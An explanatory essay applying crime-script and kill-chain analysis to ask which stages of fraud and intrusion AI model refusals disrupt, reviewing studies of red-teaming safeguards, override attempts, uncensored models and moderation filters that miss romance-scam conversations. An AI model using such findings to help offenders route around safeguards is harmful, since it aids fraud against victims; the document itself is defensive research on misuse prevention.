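# Which stages of a harmful task AI model refusals disrupt

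## What is a crime script, and what is a model refusal?

A crime script is a step-by-step account of what an offender must do, decide and have in order to commit a type of crime. Criminologists have written scripts for robbery, car theft, drug dealing, wildlife poaching and many kinds of fraud, mostly to find steps where someone could intervene. Companies that offer AI models (systems that answer questions and write text or computer code on request) also try to disrupt crimes by having their models turn down some requests that look like part of one. Broadly, a refusal occurs whenever a model or its provider, the company that runs it, withholds help.

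A model refuses one request, which usually serves one step of a crime. The refusal is a block if the offender then gives up or cannot finish, and an inconvenience if the offender finishes anyway but needs more time, money or skill, or takes more risk. Counting refusals cannot distinguish blocks from inconveniences, because the count leaves out what happens after the model declines. A crime script can at least show what else the offender needs and which steps come next.

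### Cornish's nine scenes

Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, proposed crime script analysis in his 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He took the idea from cognitive science, where Schank and Abelson had used "scripts" to describe how people know what to do in familiar situations. In their favourite example, diners enter a restaurant, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, pay and leave, without having to work out each step. Cornish thought that practised offenders run through a crime in much the same way, which is one reason a planned crime can look impulsive to an onlooker. Like a play, a crime script also has a cast, props and locations.

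Cornish himself noted a limit to the analogy. A restaurant is set up to help the diner, whereas an offender works in hostile surroundings with an unwilling victim. A crime script therefore deals mostly with getting past obstacles, and offenders add to it as they meet new ones.

Cornish offered a "universal script" of nine scenes to stop analysts from skipping the dull parts of a crime. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) lists them in order. A car theft can illustrate the scenes. Preparation is gathering tools and accomplices, entry is going to the car park, and pre-condition is waiting for the right circumstances or creating them. The instrumental pre-condition is choosing a car, the instrumental initiation is getting into it, and the instrumental actualization is starting it. The doing is driving off, the post-condition is dumping the car, and exit is getting clear of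 the scene.

Cornish's own script for a car theft leaves the pre-condition and exit scenes empty. He considered such gaps useful because they show the analyst which information is missing.

The same scenes can describe online crimes. Hutchings and Pastrana used 6,519 posts from 297 tutorial threads on one underground forum to study a fraud in which offenders use stolen pictures to pose as someone else in paid sexual chats. In their script, preparation is learning the method from other forum members, entry is obtaining the pictures, and pre-condition is inventing an identity. They also noted what offenders found difficult in each scene, because existing difficulties are a good hint about where to add more.

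Cornish warned against writing scripts that are too general. "Robbery" is too broad to be much use, and even robbery of individuals covers a range of methods. A script for muggings on the subway is at about the right level. The same caution applies to fraud and computer intrusion, where a finding about one scheme may not hold for another.

### What the scripts are for

Cornish wanted scripts to be used in situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender's character. Cornish and Clarke (2003) sorted its measures into 25 techniques. Some make crime harder (steering-column locks), riskier (better street lighting) or less rewarding (removable car radios). Others reduce provocations or remove excuses.

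A crime script shows which stage of a crime each preventive measure can disrupt. For car theft, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists vehicle alarms and immobilizers for the theft itself, attendants or exit barriers for leaving the car park, and surveillance of dumping sites for the aftermath. A model refusal is a measure that increases the effort a crime requires. Among the 25 techniques of situational crime prevention, it is probably most similar to controlling tools and weapons, whose standard example is disabling stolen phones.

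Not every step in a crime script has an obvious countermeasure, and some of the best countermeasures are not tied to any step the offender takes. In *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, a doctoral thesis at University College London, Dehghanniri reworks an earlier script in which an employee sets up a false customer and authorises fictitious invoices. The original lists measures such as staggered breaks, automatic log-outs and a second signature on new accounts. Dehghanniri argues that none of these is enough alone and adds a step in which the system prompts both the issuer and a manager to confirm each new invoice. That step comes from looking at what the organisation does, so an analyst who followed only the offender would have missed it. Refusals have a similar limit, because they can affect only the steps for which an offender asks a model for help.

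Scripts also depend on who writes them. Dehghanniri had 21 people watch the same security-camera footage of an armed robbery and independently write a script of it. All of them caught some of the main stages, but the scripts differed a lot in completeness. In a further experiment, people who knew what their script was for tended to pick details that suited that purpose and leave out others. Someone who scripts a fraud to study AI may well fill the script with things AI can do.

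### A script for email fraud

In August 2026, for example, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a crime script for business email compromise. In this fraud, someone with authority to make payments receives a message that seems to come from a superior and asks for an urgent transfer. If the victim pays, the fraudster quickly moves the money on to disguise its origin.

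The script was based on a real attempt that Cisco Talos' *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud* had described in April. The treasurer of a small community association received a request for a bank transfer, apparently from the chair. The names were right and the sum was in line with the association's usual spending, but the reason was vague and the tone slightly off. The treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request.

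The size of the target struck the author. The first four steps of the script are research, which includes finding a victim, deciding whom to impersonate and settling on a pretext. This takes time by hand, so fraudsters used to focus on large organisations, where the payout would justify the work. AI can automate all four steps and help with the fifth, fitting the message to the organisation. Fraudsters can then profit as much from small sums taken from many victims as from a large sum taken from a few.

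The sixth step is delivery of the message and the seventh is the victim's response. Talos has a suggestion for each part of the script:

- **Research.** Defenders can plant fictitious organisations for AI tools to find. Anyone who writes to one gives themselves away, and mail services can then stop that sender's other messages.
- **Writing.** AI providers might notice repeated patterns of research and message-writing, although a malicious request is hard to distinguish from ordinary business.
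- **Delivery.** Email services can limit or stop an account that behaves oddly or sends unusual volumes.
- **The victim's response.** Organisations can insist on purchase orders, checks and a delay before payment.

The author ranks delivery as the most effective of these stages at which to interrupt the crime, ahead of the writing. The post gives no figures, so the ranking is one practitioner's judgement, but there is a reasonable case for it. Every message has to be delivered, whether a person or a model wrote it, and an email service can detect unusual sending behaviour without judging whether the text is honest. The ranking also fits the change in economics, because a fraudster who relies on small sums from many victims has to send a lot of mail.

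It fits the April case less well. A single exchange with one treasurer doesn't necessarily produce unusual volume, and Talos points out that fraudsters sometimes send such mail from the superior's real account after taking it over. A telephone call stopped the April attempt at the seventh step.

### The kill chain, and four stages for comparison

Computer security has its own tradition of breaking attacks into steps. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted a military term, the "kill chain", to long-running intrusions by well-resourced spies. All three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Their chain has seven phases:

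1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching targets.
2. Weaponization: packing malicious code into something deliverable.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: setting the code off on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: leaving something behind that keeps access open.
6. Command and control: opening a channel through which the intruder can direct the machine.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came for, most often taking data.

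Whether blocking one step ends a crime depends on displacement (the offender's shift to another method, target, time or place) and on whether the step is a bottleneck, meaning one that takes a lot of money or effort and has few substitutes. Hutchins and colleagues describe an intrusion as a chain and argue that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", because an intruder has to get through every phase. But in their own example, one group of intruders made three attempts in seven months and kept returning even though each attempt failed. In December the defenders stopped the delivery. In March the intruders used the same exploit with new packaging and new delivery, which got past the earlier defences, and only a defence elsewhere in the chain stopped them. By June the defenders had defences at most phases.

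Talos calls the seven-step sequence too rigid for many real attacks and points to Attack Flow, a way of diagramming intrusions that allows branches and loops. Cornish made a similar point about crime scripts in 1994. His example was "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which has five main scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If each scene can be carried out in just two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes through the crime. Most would not work, and offenders settle on a few that do, but they can try others when a preferred route is blocked. They can also reorder scenes, carry them out at the same time or skip them.

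Four stages cover both fraud and intrusion: reconnaissance, preparation, execution and concealment. Nine scenes are too many for comparing the two, and the seven phases suit only intrusions. The table sorts steps into these stages by what the offender is doing, even if the original scheme names them differently.

| Stage | What the offender does | Cornish's scenes | Kill chain phases | Talos's email fraud |
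|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches a target | Instrumental pre-condition | Reconnaissance | Research on the victim, the person to impersonate and the pretext |
| Preparation | Gets skills, tools, identities and materials ready | Preparation, entry, pre-condition | Weaponization | Writing the message |
| Execution | Reaches the victim and carries out the crime | Instrumental initiation, instrumental actualization, doing | Delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, actions on objectives | Delivery and the victim's payment |
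| Concealment | Hides identity, traces or proceeds | Post-condition, exit | None | Moving the money on |

These stages don't fit every crime neatly. Reconnaissance and preparation can come in either order. A car thief collects tools before picking a car, while an email fraudster picks a victim before writing the message. Concealment can come before the payoff, as in ringing, where thieves hide and disguise the car before they sell it. Five of the seven kill chain phases fall under execution, so for intrusions that one stage covers many different kinds of work. The kill chain also has no phase for concealment, although spies who mean to stay in a network for years have good reason to hide.

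### The forms a refusal can take

If somebody asks a model to write an urgent payment request in a company director's name, the model may reply that it will not help. This is the plainest kind of refusal. Developers train models to refuse this way, and the user can see the refusal.

The model may instead give only general information. It might explain that such frauds exist and how staff can spot them, without writing the message. Someone counting refusals carelessly would record this as an answer, but the offender still lacks what the step needs. How much this hinders the offender depends on the step. A general explanation is nearly worthless to someone who wants a finished message, but it may be enough for someone starting reconnaissance who only wants to know how companies approve payments.

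A provider filter is a system, separate from the model, that the provider runs to check requests or answers. It can cut off an exchange even when the model would have answered or has already begun to reply. A test of the model alone can therefore make a service look more permissive than it is for customers.

Some filters pass the request to a weaker model, which answers instead. The user gets lower-quality help, and whether this hinders them depends on how hard the step is. Even fairly weak models can write a short, polite email. Finding an unknown flaw in software is much harder, so switching to a weaker model for that step could hinder the user as much as an outright refusal.

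All of these act on a request, whereas an account ban acts on the customer, who loses the service for every purpose, including lawful ones. In Cornish's terms, a refusal takes away an action and a ban takes away a prop. A ban can disrupt all four stages at once, but it usually comes after the provider has seen a pattern of use, by which time the offender may already have the help that mattered. A provider can also base a ban on evidence that no single request contains. Asking for a payment reminder is a dual-use request, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and a model that sees only that request has little evidence of the user's purpose. A provider has much more evidence if it sees the same account research forty small charities and then write to each treasurer in the chair's name.

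Filters and bans both require a provider that controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the only refusals left are those trained into the model.

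## When does losing one step stop a crime?

An offender whom a model refuses can still do the step with a search engine, a forum, a bought tool, another person, another model or hard work. The refusal hinders the offender only to the extent that the best of these substitutes is worse than the model. If the model would have taken ten minutes to produce a message and the offender can write it in thirty, the refusal adds twenty minutes.

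Whether those twenty minutes matter depends on the rest of the crime. Let mᵢ be the cost of stage i with the model's help, sᵢ its cost with the best substitute, and B the most the offender can or will spend. The refusals block the crime if

(sum of mᵢ over all stages) + (sum of sᵢ − mᵢ over the refused stages) > B

and otherwise they only inconvenience the offender. A stage with no substitute at all has an infinite sᵢ, so refusing it always blocks. If the substitute is as cheap as the model, refusing the stage does nothing.

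The burden on the offender can be hours, money, skill or the risk of arrest, and these have no obvious common unit. Hours alone are enough to show how the test works.

### An invented example

Suppose an offender is willing to spend 20 hours on a crime with the following costs. All the numbers are made up.

| Stage | Hours with the model | Hours with the best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 2 |
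| Preparation | 2 | 3 |
| Execution | 3 | 30 |
| Concealment | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 36 |

If the model refuses to help with reconnaissance, preparation and concealment, the total rises from 7 hours to 9, and the offender still finishes with 11 hours to spare. If the model refuses only execution, the total is 34 hours and the offender gives up. Ranking the two policies by number of refusals would therefore put the less effective one first, because it refuses at three of the four stages.

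If a second model can do the execution stage in 5 hours, the total falls back to 9 hours even though the first model still refuses. The refusal is then an inconvenience rather than a bottleneck, because the best substitute no longer takes 30 hours.

The result also depends on how much time the offender can spend. Someone prepared to spend 40 hours could finish even if the model refused every stage. Someone with only 8 hours could still finish after a refusal at reconnaissance or at preparation, but not after refusals at both, so small delays can together stop the crime.

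### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same comparison for the decision whether to release a model's weights. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. For example, a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same information is already on the web. Releasing a model lowers the effort a step takes from sᵢ to mᵢ, and an effective refusal raises it again. If sᵢ and mᵢ are nearly equal, neither the release nor the refusal changes much.

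In Kapoor and colleagues' framework, an analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could address it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to voice cloning, and found six incomplete. They point out that the six are not necessarily wrong, but those studies cannot show on their own that open-weight models added to the risk.

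They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open-weight model. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because models adapted to a specific person had made the work much easier for non-experts and had already caused harm. These judgments date from February 2024, and a low rating holds only while the models are no better than the older tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations fail to measure models systematically against what is available elsewhere.

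Marginal risk depends on society's other defences as well as on how much harder a refusal makes the offender's work. If email filters would have caught most of a fraudster's messages anyway, a refusal could add hours to the writing but prevent almost no harm.

### An extra hour for each victim

The 20 hours in the example were spent on a single crime. Suppose instead (again with invented numbers) that a fraudster writes to 2,000 people and four of them pay $1,000 each. At one minute per person, the work takes about 33 hours and earns about $120 an hour. If a refusal adds an hour per person, the work takes about 2,033 hours, roughly a year at a full-time job, and earns about $2 an hour. Someone pursuing a single treasurer would lose only one hour to the same refusal and would hardly notice.

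*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, uses this kind of arithmetic to explain why most internet users come to no harm despite weak security. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally be able to get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

A fraudster in this position need not give up. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take nearly the same effort however many users they target from attacks that take effort for each user. An attacker who must put effort into each user reaches far fewer people and has to find targets worth much more than average, which is possible only if wealth is visible and concentrated among a few targets. Fraudsters who lose automated research may therefore go back to large organisations,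 which Cisco Talos found they targeted before AI made small associations worth the effort. This would displace the fraud, but it would protect the thousands of small targets as well as a block would, because they would never receive a message.

This works only if the extra hour recurs with every victim. A fraudster who needs only one template loses the hour once, or less than two seconds per recipient if the template goes to 2,000 people. An automated substitute, such as another model, can also bring the extra time per victim back to nearly nothing.

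### How often offenders go elsewhere

Police and criminologists have argued for decades about whether prevention merely moves crime around. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that had looked for displacement or gave readers enough information to look for it. These yielded 574 observations, since one evaluation can check for several kinds of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure did not apply. When crime did move, the displacement was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

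That is decent evidence against the view that blocking one opportunity for crime always shifts the crime to another. The percentages are shares of observations, so 26% does not mean that a quarter of the crimes moved. *Appendix A* to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide on displacement explains that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or spreading benefits. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, and most could not be used to compare the size of the displacement with the size of the gain. The Center advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide.

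The review's findings on street crime are a poor guide to online crime. The review predates today's AI models, and the reasons street crime doesn't move elsewhere may not apply online. A thief who finds a car park guarded has to travel to another and learn its layout, whereas an offender refused by one model can try a second in the same browser. Researchers can also check the streets around a guarded car park for extra thefts, but an AI service has no surrounding area to check. A company that sees an account go unused cannot tell whether its owner gave up or went to a competitor.

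### Spam and its banks

The best evidence on bottlenecks in online crime comes from spam email, which in 2010 advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this trade from end to end, an approach Hutchings and Pastrana describe as very close to a crime script analysis. Levchenko's team collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, followed them to the shops and placed more than 100 orders. They could then see which companies registered the web addresses, hosted the sites, took the payments and shipped the goods.

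The researchers were looking for bottlenecks in the spam business. A step is not a bottleneck just because it has few suppliers. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but a new address could cost less than a dollar and spammers moved easily between registrars. Hosting was even cheaper to replace. Suppliers of the goods also seemed plentiful.

By contrast, just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. Thousands of other banks existed, but few would knowingly take the sellers as customers, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering goods for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

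The study counts two costs when a criminal business loses something it needs: the price of a replacement and the revenue it misses while looking for one. The invented example above includes only the price of a replacement. For a business with daily sales, a week without payments may cost more than any fee for a new account.

At the time, nobody had seriously tried cutting off the payments. Brand owners soon did, by complaining to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) observed this in *Priceless*, placing 429 successful orders over two years with 40 sales programs, the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened to later orders after an account fell out of use, with percentages calculated from the study's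 counts.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but it is less clear that they drove sellers out of business. Among pharmacies, the share with no further successful order was no higher after complaints than without them. Among software sellers it was higher, but the difference rests on six accounts. A forced move could still cost a seller more than $1 million, because banks held back part of a seller's revenue against future claims and a seller who left could forfeit that money.

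The software trade did collapse, and the sellers' own accounts show this better than the table does. One program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. McCoy and colleagues attribute the collapse to the persistence of one software company, which went after every program and then each new account, so that no bank had a reason to take these sellers on. The security news site Krebs on Security (2012) quoted Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, as saying that this company's campaign had also all but shut down sales of other companies' pirated software. This looks like an online case of benefits spreading.

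Pharmacies had a larger and more profitable trade to defend, and they adapted. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, but this also kept out customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Others sold unbranded versions of the drugs so that brand owners had less to complain about. Under the test, these are inconveniences, though heavy ones. Savage put the programs' net revenue at only 10–20% of sales, which left little money to absorb the losses.

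Other payment methods were poor substitutes for cards. Savage explained that American customers were unfamiliar with them and that sales fell to about a tenth without cards. The exception, he said, was frightened or desperate buyers, such as extortion victims, who will learn an unfamiliar payment method if they must. Card payments were therefore a bottleneck for selling counterfeit software but much less of one for extortion, even though both crimes end with a payment.

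Investigators had to buy something from a seller to identify its bank. McCoy (2016) later described how payment processors for counterfeiters defended the bottleneck by building systems to screen out these test purchases and sharing blacklists of suspected buyers.

The spam case is partly discouraging for refusals. Its bottleneck was access to a bank, which no model can supply or withhold. The card networks also had power over every bank that used them, but no comparable body can fine every developer whose model answers a harmful request. The method of looking for bottlenecks still applies, and Google DeepMind has since used it to study AI-assisted computer attacks.

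### From effort to harm avoided

Brand owners could try a measure and see what happened, but an AI developer would like to know before releasing a model whether its refusals will hinder offenders enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might work this out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The one in this paper concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

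The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps leading to the harm. A red team, paid by the developer to defeat its safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time and grades the answers against those the same model gives without safeguards. In a separate exercise, the developer estimates how much time account bans would add.

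The next step turns this time into risk. The developer estimates the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), the chance of success after spending time t on an attempt, p(t), and how offenders' patience varies, f(t). The expected harm per year is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral extends the block-or-inconvenience test from a single 20-hour limit to a population of offenders, averaging the chance of success over the different amounts of time they are willing to spend. Safeguards shift p(t) later. If an offender needs 20 days with an unguarded model and another 30 to evade the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success after 50 days. The developer calculates the harm with an unguarded model, with a guarded one and with no model. The harm avoided is the difference between the first two figures, and the remaining uplift is the difference between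 the last two.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that offenders make ten attempts a year, each successful attempt causes $1 million of damage, and an offender who finishes the work has a one in five chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Offenders patient enough | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 20 | 50% | $1,000,000 |
| Guarded model | 50 | 10% | $200,000 |
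| No model | 80 | 5% | $100,000 |

The safeguards prevent $800,000 of harm a year, and $100,000 of uplift remains. They work because most of the offenders run out of patience, even though the safeguards don't make anything impossible.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The most important assumption here is that offenders make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, and spend longer evading the safeguards rather than switching to another model. Suppose a rival model without safeguards could do the work in 25 days and 45% of offenders had the patience for that. Expected harm would then be $900,000 even without the developer's model, so the safeguards could avoid at most $100,000. The calculation would still show them avoiding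 $800,000, unless the developer noticed that its estimate of harm with safeguards was lower than its estimate for a world without its model.

The analysis also assumes that the AI model affects risk only by changing how much time offenders need. This leaves out an offender who has plenty of time but lacks a skill, or who fears being reported to the police after repeated attempts. The other four assumptions are that success takes at least two weeks, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that offenders need only a fixed number of answers a day. The result also depends on experts guessing offenders' patience correctly and on a red team at least as capable and motivated as the offenders. Clymer and colleagues call their analysis a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", which seems fair.

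The basic version does not distinguish between stages either. Red-team members may answer the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, and the developer may learn little about the one stage that offenders cannot do without. An appendix suggests grouping the requests by successive stages of an attempt and scoring each member by the smallest number answered in any stage. A stage that nobody could get past would then lower every member's score.

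Delay can also give a developer time to respond when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards and found that, with their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because offenders still had to do the rest of the work. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. This reasoning applies only to crimes that take a long time to carry out. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and an email fraud may need only one good message.

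## Which parts of a fraud do models refuse to help with?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked the same models for help with every stage of three frauds. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results for romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft. In a romance scam, the offender courts someone online and then asks for money. Executive impersonation works like the attempt on the association's treasurer. In identity theft, the offender uses someone's personal data, often to get into their accounts.

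### Twelve requests for each fraud

Mai and colleagues divided a fraud into six stages and wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each. Police and policy experts checked that the sequences resembled real cases. The table groups the six stages into the four stages used here.

| Stage in the study | What the offender wants | Stage used here |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | A plan, a method and tools | Preparation |
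| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Information about targets | Reconnaissance |
| Falsification | False identities, websites, profiles or documents | Preparation |
| Engagement and execution | Contact, rapport and the transfer of money or data | Execution |
| Evasion | Ways to avoid detection | Concealment |
| Scaling | Ways to reach more targets | Execution |

Preparation and execution therefore get four requests each, and reconnaissance and concealment get two each. The categories don't match the stages exactly. Planning includes some choice of victims, which is reconnaissance. Evasion covers behaving in ways that don't set off alerts, but its description doesn't mention moving stolen money, a large part of concealment.

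The team wrote each sequence for three kinds of offender: a lone novice, a lone offender with technical skills and an organised group. It wrote each of these with and without a stated harmful purpose, which made 216 requests. The team put the requests to fourteen models, some of them at several settings for how much they reason before answering, and with or without simple instructions meant to override the safeguards. It ran each of the 20,088 combinations five times.

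### What a low score means

An automated grader scored every response on two scales. Actionability measures how close the response comes to something an offender could use immediately. Information access measures how far the response goes beyond what a web search would find.

| Level | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model declines or gives no answer | The same |
| 2 | Only general information | About what a basic search would find |
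| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | Information organised better than by manual research |
| 4 | Material ready for use | Detailed guidance, including troubleshooting |
| 5 | A tool that works under human oversight | New insights and details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that needs hardly any human direction | Predictions of future developments |

Most responses scored low. The level three figures below are what remains after subtracting the published shares for the levels on either side.

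| Share of responses | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Level 3 | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Level 4 or above | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The 88.5% includes every response with only generic information, whether the model withheld specifics or couldn't provide them, so it is not a refusal rate.

The information access scale comes closer than the actionability scale to measuring uplift, meaning how much better an offender does with a model than with the best alternative. A response at level two gives the offender roughly what a search engine would, so refusing to provide it barely hinders them. A quarter of responses reached level three, where the model saves some research time and a refusal would probably be an inconvenience. The actionability scale does not make this comparison, so a message that is ready to send scores four even if the offender could have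 written it in half an hour.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give fairly little uplift for fraud unless someone makes an extensive effort to get around the safeguards. That seems right for most single requests. But if 5.6% of responses are ready to use, an offender who sent all twelve requests would receive an average of 0.7 ready-to-use items, and some frauds need only one. The 5.6% is also an average across models that differ widely.

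### Models without safeguards

Two of the fourteen models were uncensored, meaning they were open-weight models altered so that they seldom refuse. Their responses reached level four or above on actionability 22.5% of the time, compared with about 4.4% for the other twelve models, assuming every model variant answered the same number of requests. Mai and colleagues reasonably take this fivefold difference as evidence that safety training matters.

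The uncensored models were much less impressive as sources of information. Only 10.7% of their responses reached level four or above on information access, compared with roughly 7.3% for the rest. An ordinary model, Mistral Medium 2505, had the highest predicted score on that scale. Removing the safeguards seems to have made these models more likely to write things for an offender without making them much better at providing information.

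More than three quarters of the uncensored models' responses still fell short of ready-to-use material. One of the two models is a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, and it may not have been capable enough. Inability could also partly explain the guarded models' low scores. To separate refusal from inability, Clymer and colleagues propose that developers compare a model's answers with those of the same model without safeguards, but the Institute's study includes no such pair.

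The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a short summary for general readers, attributes almost all the high-scoring responses to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. Again assuming equal numbers of responses from each model, the two uncensored models account for only about a quarter of the responses that scored high on actionability. Ordinary open-weight models may have supplied many of the others, but the paper gives no count by model. Both offenders looking for a substitute and people trying to stop them would therefore be wrong to consider only uncensored models.

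The choice of model affected the scores more than anything else the team varied. For requests with no stated harmful purpose, average predicted actionability ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for the uncensored Llama. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. The kind of offender made little difference to the scores, and the simple override instructions had no detectable effect.

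### No results by stage

The study was built around the stages of a fraud, but it does not report scores for each stage. The main statistical analysis estimates the effects of the model, the type of fraud, the type of offender, the stated purpose and the override instructions, but not the effect of the stage. The further results in the appendices do not include the stage either.

This is a serious gap, because the same overall figure could describe very different situations. Each of the study's six stages accounted for a sixth of the requests. If ready-to-use responses were spread evenly, each stage would have a rate of 5.6%. If they all came from one stage, that stage would have a rate of about 34% and the others zero. It would then matter a great deal whether that stage was writing a dating profile, which an offender can do without help, or something that takes weeks to learn.

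Scores by stage would help, but they would be hard to interpret because every sequence ran in the same order, from planning to scaling, with the earlier exchanges in the model's context. A refusal at the evasion stage might therefore be a reaction to the four stages before it. In at least one run, a model did react to earlier requests. It refused a technical question about gathering information for executive impersonation, citing in its written reasoning a progression of requests that "strongly indicates malicious intent". When asked the same question on another run, it gave technical details and noted that they had both legitimate and harmful uses. Researchers would have to shuffle the order or ask about each stage in a fresh conversation to find the effect of the stage itself.

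### Technical requests and social ones

The study's comparison between frauds is the closest it comes to a finding about steps. Identity theft, in this study, involved more technical work than the other two frauds, which depend on winning someone's trust or invoking a superior's authority. The table gives the average predicted scores for requests that stated a harmful purpose.

| Fraud | Actionability | Information access |
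|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Romance scam | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| Executive impersonation | 1.62 | 1.53 |

A score of 1 is a refusal, so the models refused almost everything to do with identity theft. They helped slightly more with social manipulation, though they still mostly refused or gave basic information. Mai and colleagues suggest that the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear for social manipulation. People routinely write friendly messages to new acquaintances and short notes asking colleagues to pay invoices.

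That explanation is only partly convincing. The offender had already stated the purpose in these requests, so the model didn't need to infer it from the writing. Perhaps developers have trained their models on more examples of technical attacks, and the models have learned to refuse based more on that subject than on the intention behind the request. The study can't show whether this is true. It also compares whole frauds, each with both technical and social steps, so the contrast between kinds of request is an inference from three scenarios.

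Across models, responses scored an average of 0.86 points higher on actionability and 1.20 points higher on information access when the request did not state a harmful purpose. The difference was greatest for identity theft. The near-total refusal of technical requests therefore depends heavily on the offender admitting what the requests are for.

Provider filters have similar trouble with friendly conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, where a scammer builds trust over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. The researchers had a model write 250 week-long conversations covering first contact and trust-building, and scam experts reviewed a sample. They ran three moderation tools on these conversations and on ones from other types of scam. Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, flagged 97.6% of the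 tax scams and 75.6% of the e-commerce scams. It flagged 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and the researchers judged all of those flags to be false alarms.

The other two tools, from OpenAI and Google, mainly detect abusive language and missed all the tax and e-commerce scams too. Only the Llama Guard result is therefore evidence about romance-baiting in particular. The conversations also ended before anyone asked for money, so the filter was never tested on the most suspicious part. This matches how the business works, according to the 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. Low-level workers make contact and build trust, then hand the victim to senior staff for the investment pitch. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% worked on contact and trust-building.

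If models refused to do this work, fraudsters could lose a lot of labour, but a kind and attentive chat gives a model little reason to refuse. Models are also good at such chats. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people talk for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly a model, and each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. The sample was small, and the human partners were not real scammers.

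### How much weight the study can bear

Mai and colleagues' information scale depends on experts' judgement of what an ordinary search engine would find. Nobody tested that judgement by attempting the same tasks with a search engine. If searching is easier than the experts thought, some of the responses at level three and above gave the offender no real advantage.

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses. Its agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts. On information access, it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Grading errors matter most for high scores because those are rare. If the grader wrongly raised two responses in every hundred to level four, more than a third of the 5.6% would be mistakes.

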